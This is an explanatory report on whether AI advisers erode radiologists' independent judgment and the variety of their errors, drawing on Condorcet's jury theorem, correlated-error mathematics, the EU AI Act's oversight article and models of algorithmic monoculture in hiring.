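# Protecting independent judgment and diversity of decisions when people receive AI advice

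## Why separate judgments are worth having

An AI adviser is a system that gives a recommendation, a score or an answer to a person who makes the decision. The obvious test of such a system is whether people decide better with it than without it. Even if they do, they may stop judging cases for themselves, and many people who consult the same adviser may start making the same mistakes. How much harm either would do depends on what separate judgments contribute. Mathematicians have studied this question since the eighteenth century.

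### The situation and the two kinds of adviser

In breast cancer screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) of a woman with no symptoms and decides whether to call her back for further tests. The scan is the case, and the radiologist's evidence is the image and whatever the woman's records contain. The radiologist's unaided judgment is what she decides before seeing any AI advice. She can miss a cancer or call back a healthy woman. False alarms are common. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* cites a cohort study in which women screened yearly for ten years had a more than 50% chance of at least one false alarm.

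An AI adviser can be a predictive tool or a chat assistant. A predictive tool, such as the computer-aided detection that offers radiologists a second opinion, takes a scan and returns a score or a label, say 83 out of 100 for suspicion, perhaps with a mark over the suspicious region. A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from very large amounts of it, and answers in sentences. A radiologist could describe what she sees, ask what it might be, and get an argument, some alternatives and replies to her follow-up questions. Findings about one kind of adviser may not hold for the other, because a predictive tool normally gives everyone who submits the same scan the same score, while a chat assistant's answer depends on how the person words the question and can change from one attempt to the next.

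More than one person often judges the same case. Two radiologists may read the same scan, or a woman who doubts one reading may ask for another. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent mammogram assessments by three rules, one of them a plain majority vote. Under every rule, the combined assessments detected more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, also found that pooling improved accuracy, using judgments from 13 raters on 300 X-rays of the lower spine and 14 raters on 100 MRI scans. The gains came from combining the judgments of people who had looked separately, with no AI adviser involved.

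### Votes

For yes-or-no decisions, the standard account of that gain is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions. The first, competence, is that every judge has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The second, independence, is that whether one judge is right gives no information about whether another is. If both hold, the probability that a majority is right rises as the (odd) number of judges grows, and approaches 1.

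Suppose three radiologists are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such readers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%. If all three instead copy one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and adding more readers who copy it doesn't help. The extra 8.4 points come from scans on which one reader errs and the other two outvote her, which can't happen when all three copy the same source.

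Both assumptions matter. If three independent readers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any of them alone. Independence is also harder to achieve than it sounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, common causes correlate people's votes even when they never speak to each other. Radiologists see the same image, learned from similar textbooks and may work in the same bad light. If one of them errs, the scan is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to err too.

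One can try to save the theorem by looking at one type of scan at a time, which holds the shared causes fixed. This tends to restore independence but violate the theorem's competence requirement. On scans where dense tissue hides the tumour, each reader may be right only 30% of the time, and a majority of three is then right 21.6% of the time. For someone testing an adviser, the right baseline is therefore the same people unaided, who already share some of their errors, rather than perfect independence.

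### Numerical guesses

Many judgments are numbers, and for these the squared error of the average guess exactly equals the average squared error of the guesses minus their variance. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan and the Santa Fe Institute, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It holds whether or not the guesses are independent or the people making them are competent.

Say three radiologists estimate the width of a tumour at 40, 55 and 61 millimetres, and a pathologist later measures it at 50.

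- The average guess is 52, so its squared error is 2² = 4.
- The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 121, which average 82.
- The squared distances of the guesses from 52 are 144, 9 and 81, which average 78.
- And 82 − 78 = 4.

The proof starts from the fact that each guess's difference from the truth is its difference from the average guess plus the average guess's difference from the truth. When that sum is squared and averaged over the guesses, the cross term vanishes, because differences from an average sum to zero. This leaves the variance of the guesses plus the squared error of the average guess. Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average guess can never exceed the average squared error of the guesses. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), this weaker conclusion also holds for many other measures of error, provided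 the measure is strictly convex, which means roughly that large errors count more than proportionately.

More variety in the guesses does not necessarily reduce the error of their average, because the two terms on the right of the identity do not move separately. If the guesses were 28, 58 and 70, their average would still be 52, but the variance would be 312, four times as large. The average squared error would rise to 316, and the error of the average would still be 4. Romaniega (2023), a critic of the mathematical case for diversity, stresses that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. A low average error guarantees a good average guess, but a large variance does not.

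In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) defines the useful kind of variety as weakly correlated errors across the members of a crowd, and distinguishes this from scattered estimates. Douven also cautions, citing recent analyses of professional forecasts, that a simple average often beats a randomly chosen forecaster by only a modest margin.

### How many judges a group is worth

Error correlation measures how strongly two judges' errors rise and fall together across cases, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they follow an identical pattern. It enters the mathematics once one asks how well an average does over many cases instead of one. Page splits the expected squared error of the average of n judges into three parts:

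B² + V/n + ((n − 1)/n) C

Here B is the judges' average bias (how far they lean in one direction over the long run), V is their average variance, and C is the average covariance between pairs of them. Adding judges shrinks V/n towards zero, but it leaves B² unchanged and makes the covariance term grow towards C.

Now suppose every judge has the same variance and every pair the same error correlation r. Then C = rV, and the last two parts add up to V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of m fully independent judges would have V/m in their place. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as that of the correlated group:

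n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 3.6 independent judges, and at a correlation of 0.77 they count as 1.3. Adding more judges helps little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At 0.2, a hundred judges count as 4.8, and the limit is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed for a more general model that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be remarkably low.

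Most of the recent measurements concern language models judging alongside one another, not advising people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges under a formula Kohli credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against roughly 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators count as about 4 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of material. That estimate is rough because it comes from drawing ten labels per question from pooled human answers, which made it impossible to track any one person's errors across questions.

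The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. It probably overstates how much the models think alike, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, 0 or 1, and all the models face the same outcome. By this definition, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. These are also older models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) counted answers as right or wrong and found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two texts was better. At that correlation, three models from three companies are still worth only 1.4 independent judges. Neither study tested the models on scans, but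 a radiologist who checks one chat assistant against another may be getting much less than a second opinion.

The effective number has two blind spots. Correlation ignores any constant lean, so if every reader overestimates tumours by five millimetres, r can be zero while the average is still five millimetres out. And the formula concerns averages. Hossain and colleagues, whose bank of ten smaller judges counted as 3.5 at a correlation of 0.206, warn that the number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A small worked case makes the gap visible. Let three readers each err on 30 of the same 100 scans, and vary only where the errors fall:

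| Where the errors fall | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Scans the majority gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readers err on the same 30 scans | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Exactly two readers err together on each of 45 scans | 0.29 | 1.9 | 55 |
| Errors fall independently | 0 | 3 | 78.4 on average |
| No two readers ever err on the same scan | −0.43 | 21 | 100 |

The pattern with errors in pairs has a lower correlation than outright copying and a worse majority, because every error there carries a second vote with it and that is just enough to win. (Negative correlations like the one in the bottom row are rare in practice, since shared causes usually push errors together.)

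Skill matters as well as independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote on one dataset, while a mixed group of eleven models, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, reached 91.5%. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. For example, if an unbiased forecaster has an error variance of 1, averaging her forecasts with those of an equally good colleague whose errors correlate with hers at 0.9 lowers the variance only to 0.95. Averaging them with those of an independent, unbiased forecaster who has twice the error variance lowers it to 0.75.

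### Whether people judge, and whether they differ

An adviser can affect whether each radiologist in a group still judges for herself, meaning that she examines the scan and reaches a view that her own evidence could have changed. It can also affect whether the radiologists still differ, with their errors falling on different scans. It helps to keep these two effects separate because people use the word "independence" for both, and researchers define it in several competing ways.

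People can each make their own judgment and still all reach the same one. Five radiologists in separate rooms, with no AI adviser, might each look carefully at a scan and miss the same tumour because dense tissue covers it. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets* describes an attempt to pick training cases that mislead most scan readers in a group, using the group's past readings and features of the images. The method depends on readers sharing predictable pitfalls.

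People's decisions can also differ without anyone exercising judgment. Suppose five hospitals buy predictive tools from five companies, and in each hospital the radiologist signs whatever the tool returns. The radiologists' errors will differ as much as the products do, and a vote among the five may still be fairly accurate. But nobody has looked at the scans, so if a new scanner causes one of the tools to make errors, the radiologist who signs its output will not notice. Nor will a warning in a woman's records affect the decision if the tool never received it. Measuring only variety would miss this problem, just as checking only that each reader forms her own view would miss the problem with the five who all overlooked the tumour.

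Higher individual accuracy does not guarantee higher group accuracy. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulated artificial agents that each predicted whether an outcome would be good or bad from a few of its many attributes, then took the majority prediction. In some runs agents learned alone, and in others they could copy the model of a more successful agent. Copying made the majority less accurate. Majorities were most accurate when agents learned alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong, but these conditions also produced the least accurate individuals. The simulation included no people and no AI adviser, so it shows only that individual and group accuracy can move in opposite directions.

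If the three radiologists in the voting example all followed the same adviser on every scan, and it was right 75% of the time, each radiologist's accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%, but the accuracy of their majority vote would fall from 78.4% to 75%. A trial that scored each radiologist separately would show the five-point gain but not the drop in the majority's accuracy.

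## Stating what is to be protected

A trial can show that an AI adviser harms independence or diversity only if the trial's designers decide beforehand what would count as harm. "Independence" and "diversity" each have several meanings, and a radiologist can keep her independence in one sense while losing it in another.

### Four meanings of independence

For a radiologist who reads mammograms with an adviser, independence can mean any of the following:

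- Procedural independence: she formed her judgment before she saw the advice, or without seeing it at all.
- Statistical independence: among cases with the same truth and the same relevant features, knowing that she erred says nothing about whether a colleague erred.
- Causal independence: if her own evidence had differed in a way that mattered, and the advice had stayed the same, her final decision would have differed too.
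- Retained capacity: when the advice is missing or wrong, she can still judge the case, or recognise that she can't and decline to.

Procedural independence is the easiest to verify, because software can record when she entered her judgment and when the advice appeared. But it covers only that first judgment. She might read a scan carefully, enter "no recall", and drop that view as soon as she sees the AI's score. Statistical independence is a property of a group's judgments over many cases, not of any single reading.

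The causal definition holds the advice fixed because the radiologist's evidence also reaches her through the adviser. A predictive tool analyses the same scan that she sees. If a tumour is visible, the score goes up, and a radiologist who signs whatever the tool returns will seem to respond to the tumour. With a chat assistant, she types in what she sees, and the reply changes with her description. Testing whether she judges for herself would require keeping the score at, say, 20 while changing the scan, or adding something to the patient's records that the tool never received. Her independence is a matter of degree, since she might overrule a low score for an obvious mass but not for a faint distortion.

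A person can lose retained capacity while keeping causal independence. Suppose a tool marks suspicious regions on a scan, and a radiologist inspects every mark and dismisses many, so her decisions depend on what she finds there. After two years, she may have become worse at searching the unmarked tissue, and nobody would notice until the tool was down for a day. The ability to decline also matters, because a radiologist who knows she can't read a scan alone can pass it to a colleague.

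### What statistical independence holds fixed

Because shared causes can correlate the opinions of people who never communicate, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, separate causal dependence, where one person's opinion affects another's, from probabilistic dependence, where the opinions are correlated. The paper distinguishes four kinds of probabilistic independence, according to what one has to know before one person's opinion stops giving information about another's:

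- nothing (unconditional independence);
- the truth (state-conditional independence);
- everything that influenced more than one of the opinions (common-cause-conditional independence);
- the truth and all of those common influences (problem-conditional independence).

Competent radiologists' judgments are normally not unconditionally independent. If one radiologist calls a woman back, that is evidence that she has cancer, which makes a colleague more likely to call her back too. This link disappears once we condition on whether she has cancer. Condorcet's theorem normally relies on this state-conditional independence, which fails when something besides the truth influences both people. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunny weather makes jurors lenient. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunshine, and therefore makes another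 vote to acquit more likely.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if no opinion causes another, the opinions are independent once one fixes all their common causes. A majority theorem needs independence between the events of each person being right. One can derive that from independent opinions only by fixing the truth as well, and the truth may not be one of the common causes. Suppose jurors learn that the defendant in a homicide case had bought cyanide. The purchase made the murder easier to commit and makes the jurors more suspicious, but whether he committed it doesn't influence them. The problem-conditional version of independence fixes both the common causes and the truth. It usually holds when people don't influence one another, though there are exceptions, such as when predictions of a bank run help to cause one.

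With this version, the guarantee about large groups is weaker than Condorcet's. In the simplest case that Dietrich and Spiekermann consider, each person is probably right on easy problems and just as likely to be wrong on hard ones. Say each radiologist is right on 80% of easy scans and 20% of hard ones, and 90% of scans are easy. One radiologist is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of three is right 81.7% of the time. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%, the share of easy scans, but never exceeds it. On hard scans, adding radiologists makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

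A shared adviser's output is a common cause in this sense. If a tester holds it fixed along with the other common causes, radiologists who all copy it will count as independent, because once the output is known, one radiologist's decision adds no information about another's. To detect the adviser's influence, the tester must therefore let the advice vary. With a predictive tool, she can't hold the exact scan fixed either, since the scan determines the score. She can instead hold broader features fixed, such as tissue density and tumour size, and compare how often the same radiologists err together when they have advice and when they don't. This comparison matters because misleading advice makes a scan hard for everyone who sees the advice. If the adviser is wrong on 15% of scans, and radiologists follow it so closely that they are usually wrong whenever it is, their majority can't be right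 on more than about 85% of scans, however many of them vote.

### What can vary, and who gets turned away

Variety of decisions is the extent to which people decide differently when given the same case. We can measure it without knowing which decisions are correct. Variety of errors is the extent to which people make errors on different cases. This variety makes a second reader useful.

People can also differ in their reasons or methods. One radiologist may start by comparing a scan with an earlier one, and another by comparing the two breasts. They might agree on every scan this year, then start to disagree when the hospital loses its archive of earlier scans, because only the first method needs it. If an AI adviser led both to start from the areas it marks on the scan, the hospital would lose the protection of having a second method when one fails, even if neither radiologist's decisions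 changed.

Finally, one person's choices can vary over time. A radiologist who reads the same scan differently on Monday and Friday is inconsistent, while one who tries a new way of searching may be learning something. An adviser could reduce both kinds of variation, so anyone measuring variation over time has to specify which kind they are counting.

Even a loss of variety in errors can be harmless. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10 of 100 cancers, and four of these are the same. An adviser then helps each radiologist catch the six that the other had caught. Both now miss only the same four cancers, so their error correlation rises from 0.33 to 1, but between them they still catch every cancer that either caught before. A test should therefore count the cases on which people err together, as well as measure how strongly their errors correlate.

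Outcome homogenisation concerns the people whom decisions affect. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines "systemic failure" as a person getting a bad outcome from every decision-maker in a system. It measures homogenisation by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the decisions were unrelated. For example, if three employers each reject half of all applicants, the expected rate of rejection by all three is one in eight. If the observed rate is 30%, the ratio is 2.4. Dividing by the expected rate keeps a system from looking homogeneous just because its decisions are inaccurate.

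Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people, because when the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of candidates without one. They imagine two firms that hire one person each, in turn, from three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out under 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own, she misses out under 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also a third. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has argued that when firms share a screening algorithm, some candidates never reach a human recruiter at any firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered usually brings little benefit to someone who doesn't get the job.

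This argument is much weaker for mammograms, because a screening programme doesn't have a fixed number of call-backs. If several hospitals rely on a tool that misses a woman's tumour, a second opinion from another of those hospitals may not help her, and the missed call-back doesn't free a place for another woman.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the first three definitions of independence to five awkward cases, and adds whether people's decisions vary.

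| Case | Procedural | Statistical | Causal | Decisions vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees, unaided, because the answer is plain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two doctors never met but learned from one textbook | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| A personalised adviser leads users who don't think to different answers | No | Can be | No | Yes |
| People differ because they guess | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
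| A person checks the advice carefully, then adopts it | No | Depends on the group | Yes | Depends on the group |

Suppose a scan shows a large, bright mass and five radiologists all call the woman back. The causal definition correctly excludes this from homogenisation, because each radiologist would have decided differently had there been no mass, though someone who counted only decisions might suspect it. Agreement is more suspicious when scans are hard. Five independent readers who are each right 99% of the time are unanimous on 95% of scans, but if they are each right 70% of the time, they are unanimous on only 17%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) therefore proposes adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracy first, and treating only the remaining shortfall in disagreement as evidence of dependence. It also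 points out that a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether all its members are right or all are wrong.

The example of the two doctors with the same textbook requires a different definition. Suppose the book taught them that a certain pattern of calcium specks is harmless, when it sometimes isn't. The doctors are independent in the procedural and causal senses, because both examine their scans and neither has influenced the other. But a woman whose scan has those specks gains little by getting a second opinion from the other doctor. The doctors are not independent under the statistical definition, provided that we hold constant the features of the case but not the textbook. They would share this error without any adviser, so it belongs in the unaided baseline.

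A chat assistant that remembers each doctor's past reports might give more cautious answers to more cautious doctors. If the doctors all paste its replies into their reports, their decisions will vary and their errors may be uncorrelated, even though none of them has used their own judgment. Under the causal definition, these decisions correctly don't count as independent, but only because the definition holds the advice constant. Otherwise they would count, since each doctor's description of the scan affects her final decision by changing what the assistant writes.

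People who guess by tossing a coin pass even more of the tests. They use no advice, their errors are unrelated and their decisions vary a great deal. They fail the causal test because their decisions don't depend on what the scan shows. Their variety is also useless, since a majority vote among them is right only half the time, however many people vote.

The last case is a radiologist who sees a score of 83, examines the region, compares it with an earlier scan and agrees. By the procedural definition she isn't independent, because she never judged the scan unaided. This seems wrong, because she would have rejected the score if the region had looked benign. The causal definition counts her as independent. However, twenty colleagues who check the tool's marks this carefully could still all miss a tumour that it left unmarked.

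The causal definition thus gives the right answer in every case except the shared textbook. The statistical definition handles that case correctly but doesn't distinguish guessing or personalised copying from judgment. Neither definition covers whether a radiologist could manage without the tool, so retained capacity needs a separate test.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and systems in products that the safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output,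 override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

None of these rules apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. New units of an older model count as already on the market if the design has not changed.

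For a mammography tool sold as a medical device, the relevant date is normally 2 August 2028. According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the political agreement behind the postponement leaves medical technologies under both the AI Act and the EU's rules for devices. However, the new regulation lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025, discussed in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026), would go further and move medical devices to another part of Annex I. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. Article 14 does not cover a general chat assistant that a radiologist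 consults on her own initiative, unless the assistant itself counts as a high-risk system.

Of the four meanings of independence, Article 14 comes closest to retained capacity. It requires that a radiologist be able to reject the output, but not that she can still read a scan well without it. The duty about automation bias concerns awareness, and a radiologist who is aware of the bias can still approve every output. The article also does not require her to form a judgment before she sees the score.

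The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system arguably implies causal independence, since a person whose decision never departs from the output isn't overseeing the system, but the article contains no test for this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address.

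The article does not address variety across people. Ten hospitals could each comply with it and all miss the same tumours. Its closest provision requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. (There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.) The two people work separately, but both are checking a match the system has already proposed, so a misleading match that convinces one may well convince the other.

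### A criterion for the mammogram readers

A hospital that wants to protect both its radiologists' judgment and the variety of their errors therefore has to write its own criterion. The criterion below allows radiologists to agree with one another and to look at the advice first. The hospital would have to decide before the test how large a shortfall it will tolerate on each point.

- With the advice held constant, each radiologist's decision changes when the scan or the woman's records change in a way that should change it. When the advice is wrong, she rejects it about as often as she would have read such scans correctly unaided.
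- Without the advice, each radiologist is about as accurate as she was before the adviser arrived, and she still passes on scans that she can't judge.
- Cancers that most of the radiologists miss, and healthy women whom most of them call back, are no more common than when the same radiologists read comparable scans unaided. If several hospitals share the adviser, the same holds for cancers that all of the hospitals would miss.

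## Deciding when variety is worth its cost

How large a shortfall a hospital should tolerate depends on how valuable the differences between its radiologists are. In some settings, differences between judges catch errors that would otherwise get through, while in others they only make the outcome depend on who handles the file. Much of the theory comes from hiring, where researchers have studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that make similar errors. The algorithms in this theory are predictive tools that rank or score people, and their users follow them completely. People who only receive advice sometimes overrule it, so the theory probably overstates how similar their decisions become.

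### A better ranking and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Their model has four steps:

1. Every candidate has a true value to an employer, which neither firm can observe.
2. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates. It can use its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other recruiter's, or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than a recruiter's, but every firm that buys it gets the same one.
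3. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.
4. Welfare is the combined true value of the two people they hire.

Suppose one candidate is a star and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the star first 60% of the time, and the vendor's ranking does so 80% of the time. When a ranking doesn't put her first, it places her so low that no firm using it will hire her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the star.

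| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm buys the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| This firm buys the ranking | 56% | 40% |

The 56% is a firm's chance of hiring the star when it buys the ranking and its competitor doesn't. If it hires first, it gets her 80% of the time. If it hires second, it gets her only when the ranking puts her first and the other firm's recruiter has missed her, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. The average of the two is 56%.

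Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does. But when both buy, each has a 40% chance of getting the star, down from 42% when neither does. Because they share one ranking, a single mistake leaves her unhired, which happens 20% of the time. With two recruiters, she goes unhired only if both miss her, which happens 16% of the time.

The firms hurt themselves by sharing the vendor's ranking only if it puts the star first between 75% and 84% of the time. Above 84%, both would be better off sharing it. Between 60% and 75%, only one firm would buy it, because a firm whose rival had bought it would do better with its own recruiter.

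Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the recruiters are, some harmful level of accuracy exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second then gains from having its own ranking, since its first choice may still be available. Second, this firm must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

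The proof starts with a shared ranking that is exactly as accurate as a recruiter. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor buys this ranking does better with its own recruiter. As the ranking improves, it reaches a point where that firm is indifferent between the two. If both firms buy at that point, each does only as well as if it had kept its recruiter while its competitor bought. By the second condition, this is worse than if neither had bought. If the ranking then improves slightly more, buying becomes strictly better for each firm, but both still end up worse off than if neither had bought. In the example, firms become indifferent at 75% accuracy, where each has a 37.5% chance of getting the star.

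The conditions do not always hold. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Under another model, with 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better by using its competitor's ranking. The losses may also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, sharing reduces welfare by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases in which sharing turns total welfare from positive to negative, but these require candidates who cost more than they produce.

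Later work mostly suggests the problem is milder. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly if firms that share an algorithm use its output strategically instead of simply following it.

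The result also depends heavily on how independent the recruiters are. In the star example, if the two recruiters' errors had a correlation of only 0.17, both would miss her 20% of the time, as often as the shared ranking does. Radiologists already share some errors when unaided, so their correlation could easily be higher, and they would then have little variety to lose.

### Who gets hired, and who bears the risk

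With many firms, sharing can do much more harm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which firms agree on what makes a good applicant but estimate each applicant's value with error. Applicants have their own preferences among firms and accept the best offer they get. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and firms fill every job.

In the model's equilibrium, every firm sets the same cutoff. When firms share an evaluation, an applicant gets a job if her single score exceeds the cutoff, and when they evaluate her separately, she gets a job if her highest score does. With many firms, every applicant has many chances at a lucky score, so everyone's best score lies about equally far above their true value. The best scores therefore put applicants in nearly the right order. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, separate evaluations lead the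 market to hire almost only the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm's evaluations are.

The proof requires very large errors to be rare (technically, the tail of the error distribution must be lighter than exponential). If they are common enough, a single very large overestimate can get any applicant hired. According to Hedden and Raghavan, later work by Peng and Garg shows that in that case separate evaluations do no better than a lottery as the number of firms grows.

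Peng and Garg simulate a market with 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, in which true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. With 25 firms, one can work out each applicant's chances from the large-market version of the model:

| Applicant's true value | Shared evaluation: any job | Shared: first-choice job | Separate evaluations: any job | Separate: first-choice job |
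|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | Almost 100% | 34% |

Under a shared evaluation, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds work gets their first choice. An applicant with a value of 0.6 then has a 60% chance of her favourite job and a 40% chance of nothing. Separate evaluations would make her almost certain to find work, but at a firm she likes less, so she will prefer them if she is cautious. An applicant with a value of 0.3 is better off with the shared evaluation, because only its mistakes give her a chance. The firms do worse under the shared evaluation because they sometimes hire her over better applicants.

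Separate evaluations also give an advantage to people who can afford to apply more often, because each extra application is another chance at a high score. Under a shared evaluation, extra applications make no difference. Peng and Garg cite American admissions data in which students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Protecting variety among colleges could therefore favour the rich unless applicants send similar numbers of applications.

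### The case for consistency

All these gains from variety come from combining judgments, by vote or by market. If each case goes to a single judge, variation between judges adds to the expected error, and the diversity prediction theorem gives the amount. In the earlier example of three radiologists estimating a tumour's width, averaging their guesses gives a squared error of 4. If the hospital sends the scan to one of them at random, the expected squared error is 82, and the difference of 78 is the variance of their guesses.

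Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. It adds error, and it is unfair because two people with the same case get different outcomes depending on who handles it. Individuals are inconsistent too. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that when pathologists assessed the same biopsy twice, their two assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. Kahneman and his co-authors have proposed remedies ranging from having people follow similar procedures, to giving them algorithmic advice, to replacing them with algorithms.

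Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether algorithms could make people more consistent. They asked 643 people, recruited online, to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. A control group reviewed them one by one without help. A second group also reviewed them one by one, but saw estimates from a statistical model trained on real prices, a predictive tool in this report's sense. Two more groups saw no estimates from the model and instead reviewed pairs of apartments. An algorithm chose pairs that the person had ordered differently from how most people would, and one of these two groups was told about the conflict.

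Compared with the control group, all three of these groups revised their estimates more, became more accurate and moved closer to one another. The effects were larger with the model's estimates than with the chosen pairs. Telling people that they disagreed with the majority made no significant difference beyond showing them the pair. Because the method of chosen pairs needs only other people's comparisons, it is useful where nobody knows the right answers, but it could also spread a mistake that most people make.

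The main test of consistency measured how far each estimate lay from the group's average. This shows that people agreed more, but not whether their remaining errors became more correlated, which matters to anyone who later averages the estimates. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If an adviser persuaded all three radiologists that the 50-millimetre-wide tumour measured 59 millimetres, the variance of their estimates would fall to zero, but each would have a squared error of 81, almost exactly the average squared error before the advice.

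### Three objections to monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against three objections, about exclusion, agency and information. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model that helped to start the worry about monoculture.

Even though the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm might make it likelier that a whole social group misses out. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. It seems much more likely that one shared ranking would put a whole group in the bottom ten than that 90 separate rankings all would. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the rankings, any given group is as likely to miss out under a shared ranking as under separate ones.

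A tester usually does know something, or can find out. If the available algorithms are all extremely biased against some group, sharing one guarantees that a group misses out, as Hedden and Raghavan accept. In Peng and Garg's model, the number of jobs is fixed, so the number of people without work stays the same, but under a shared evaluation more of them are people whom accurate firms would have hired. Those people have a complaint even if someone else gained.

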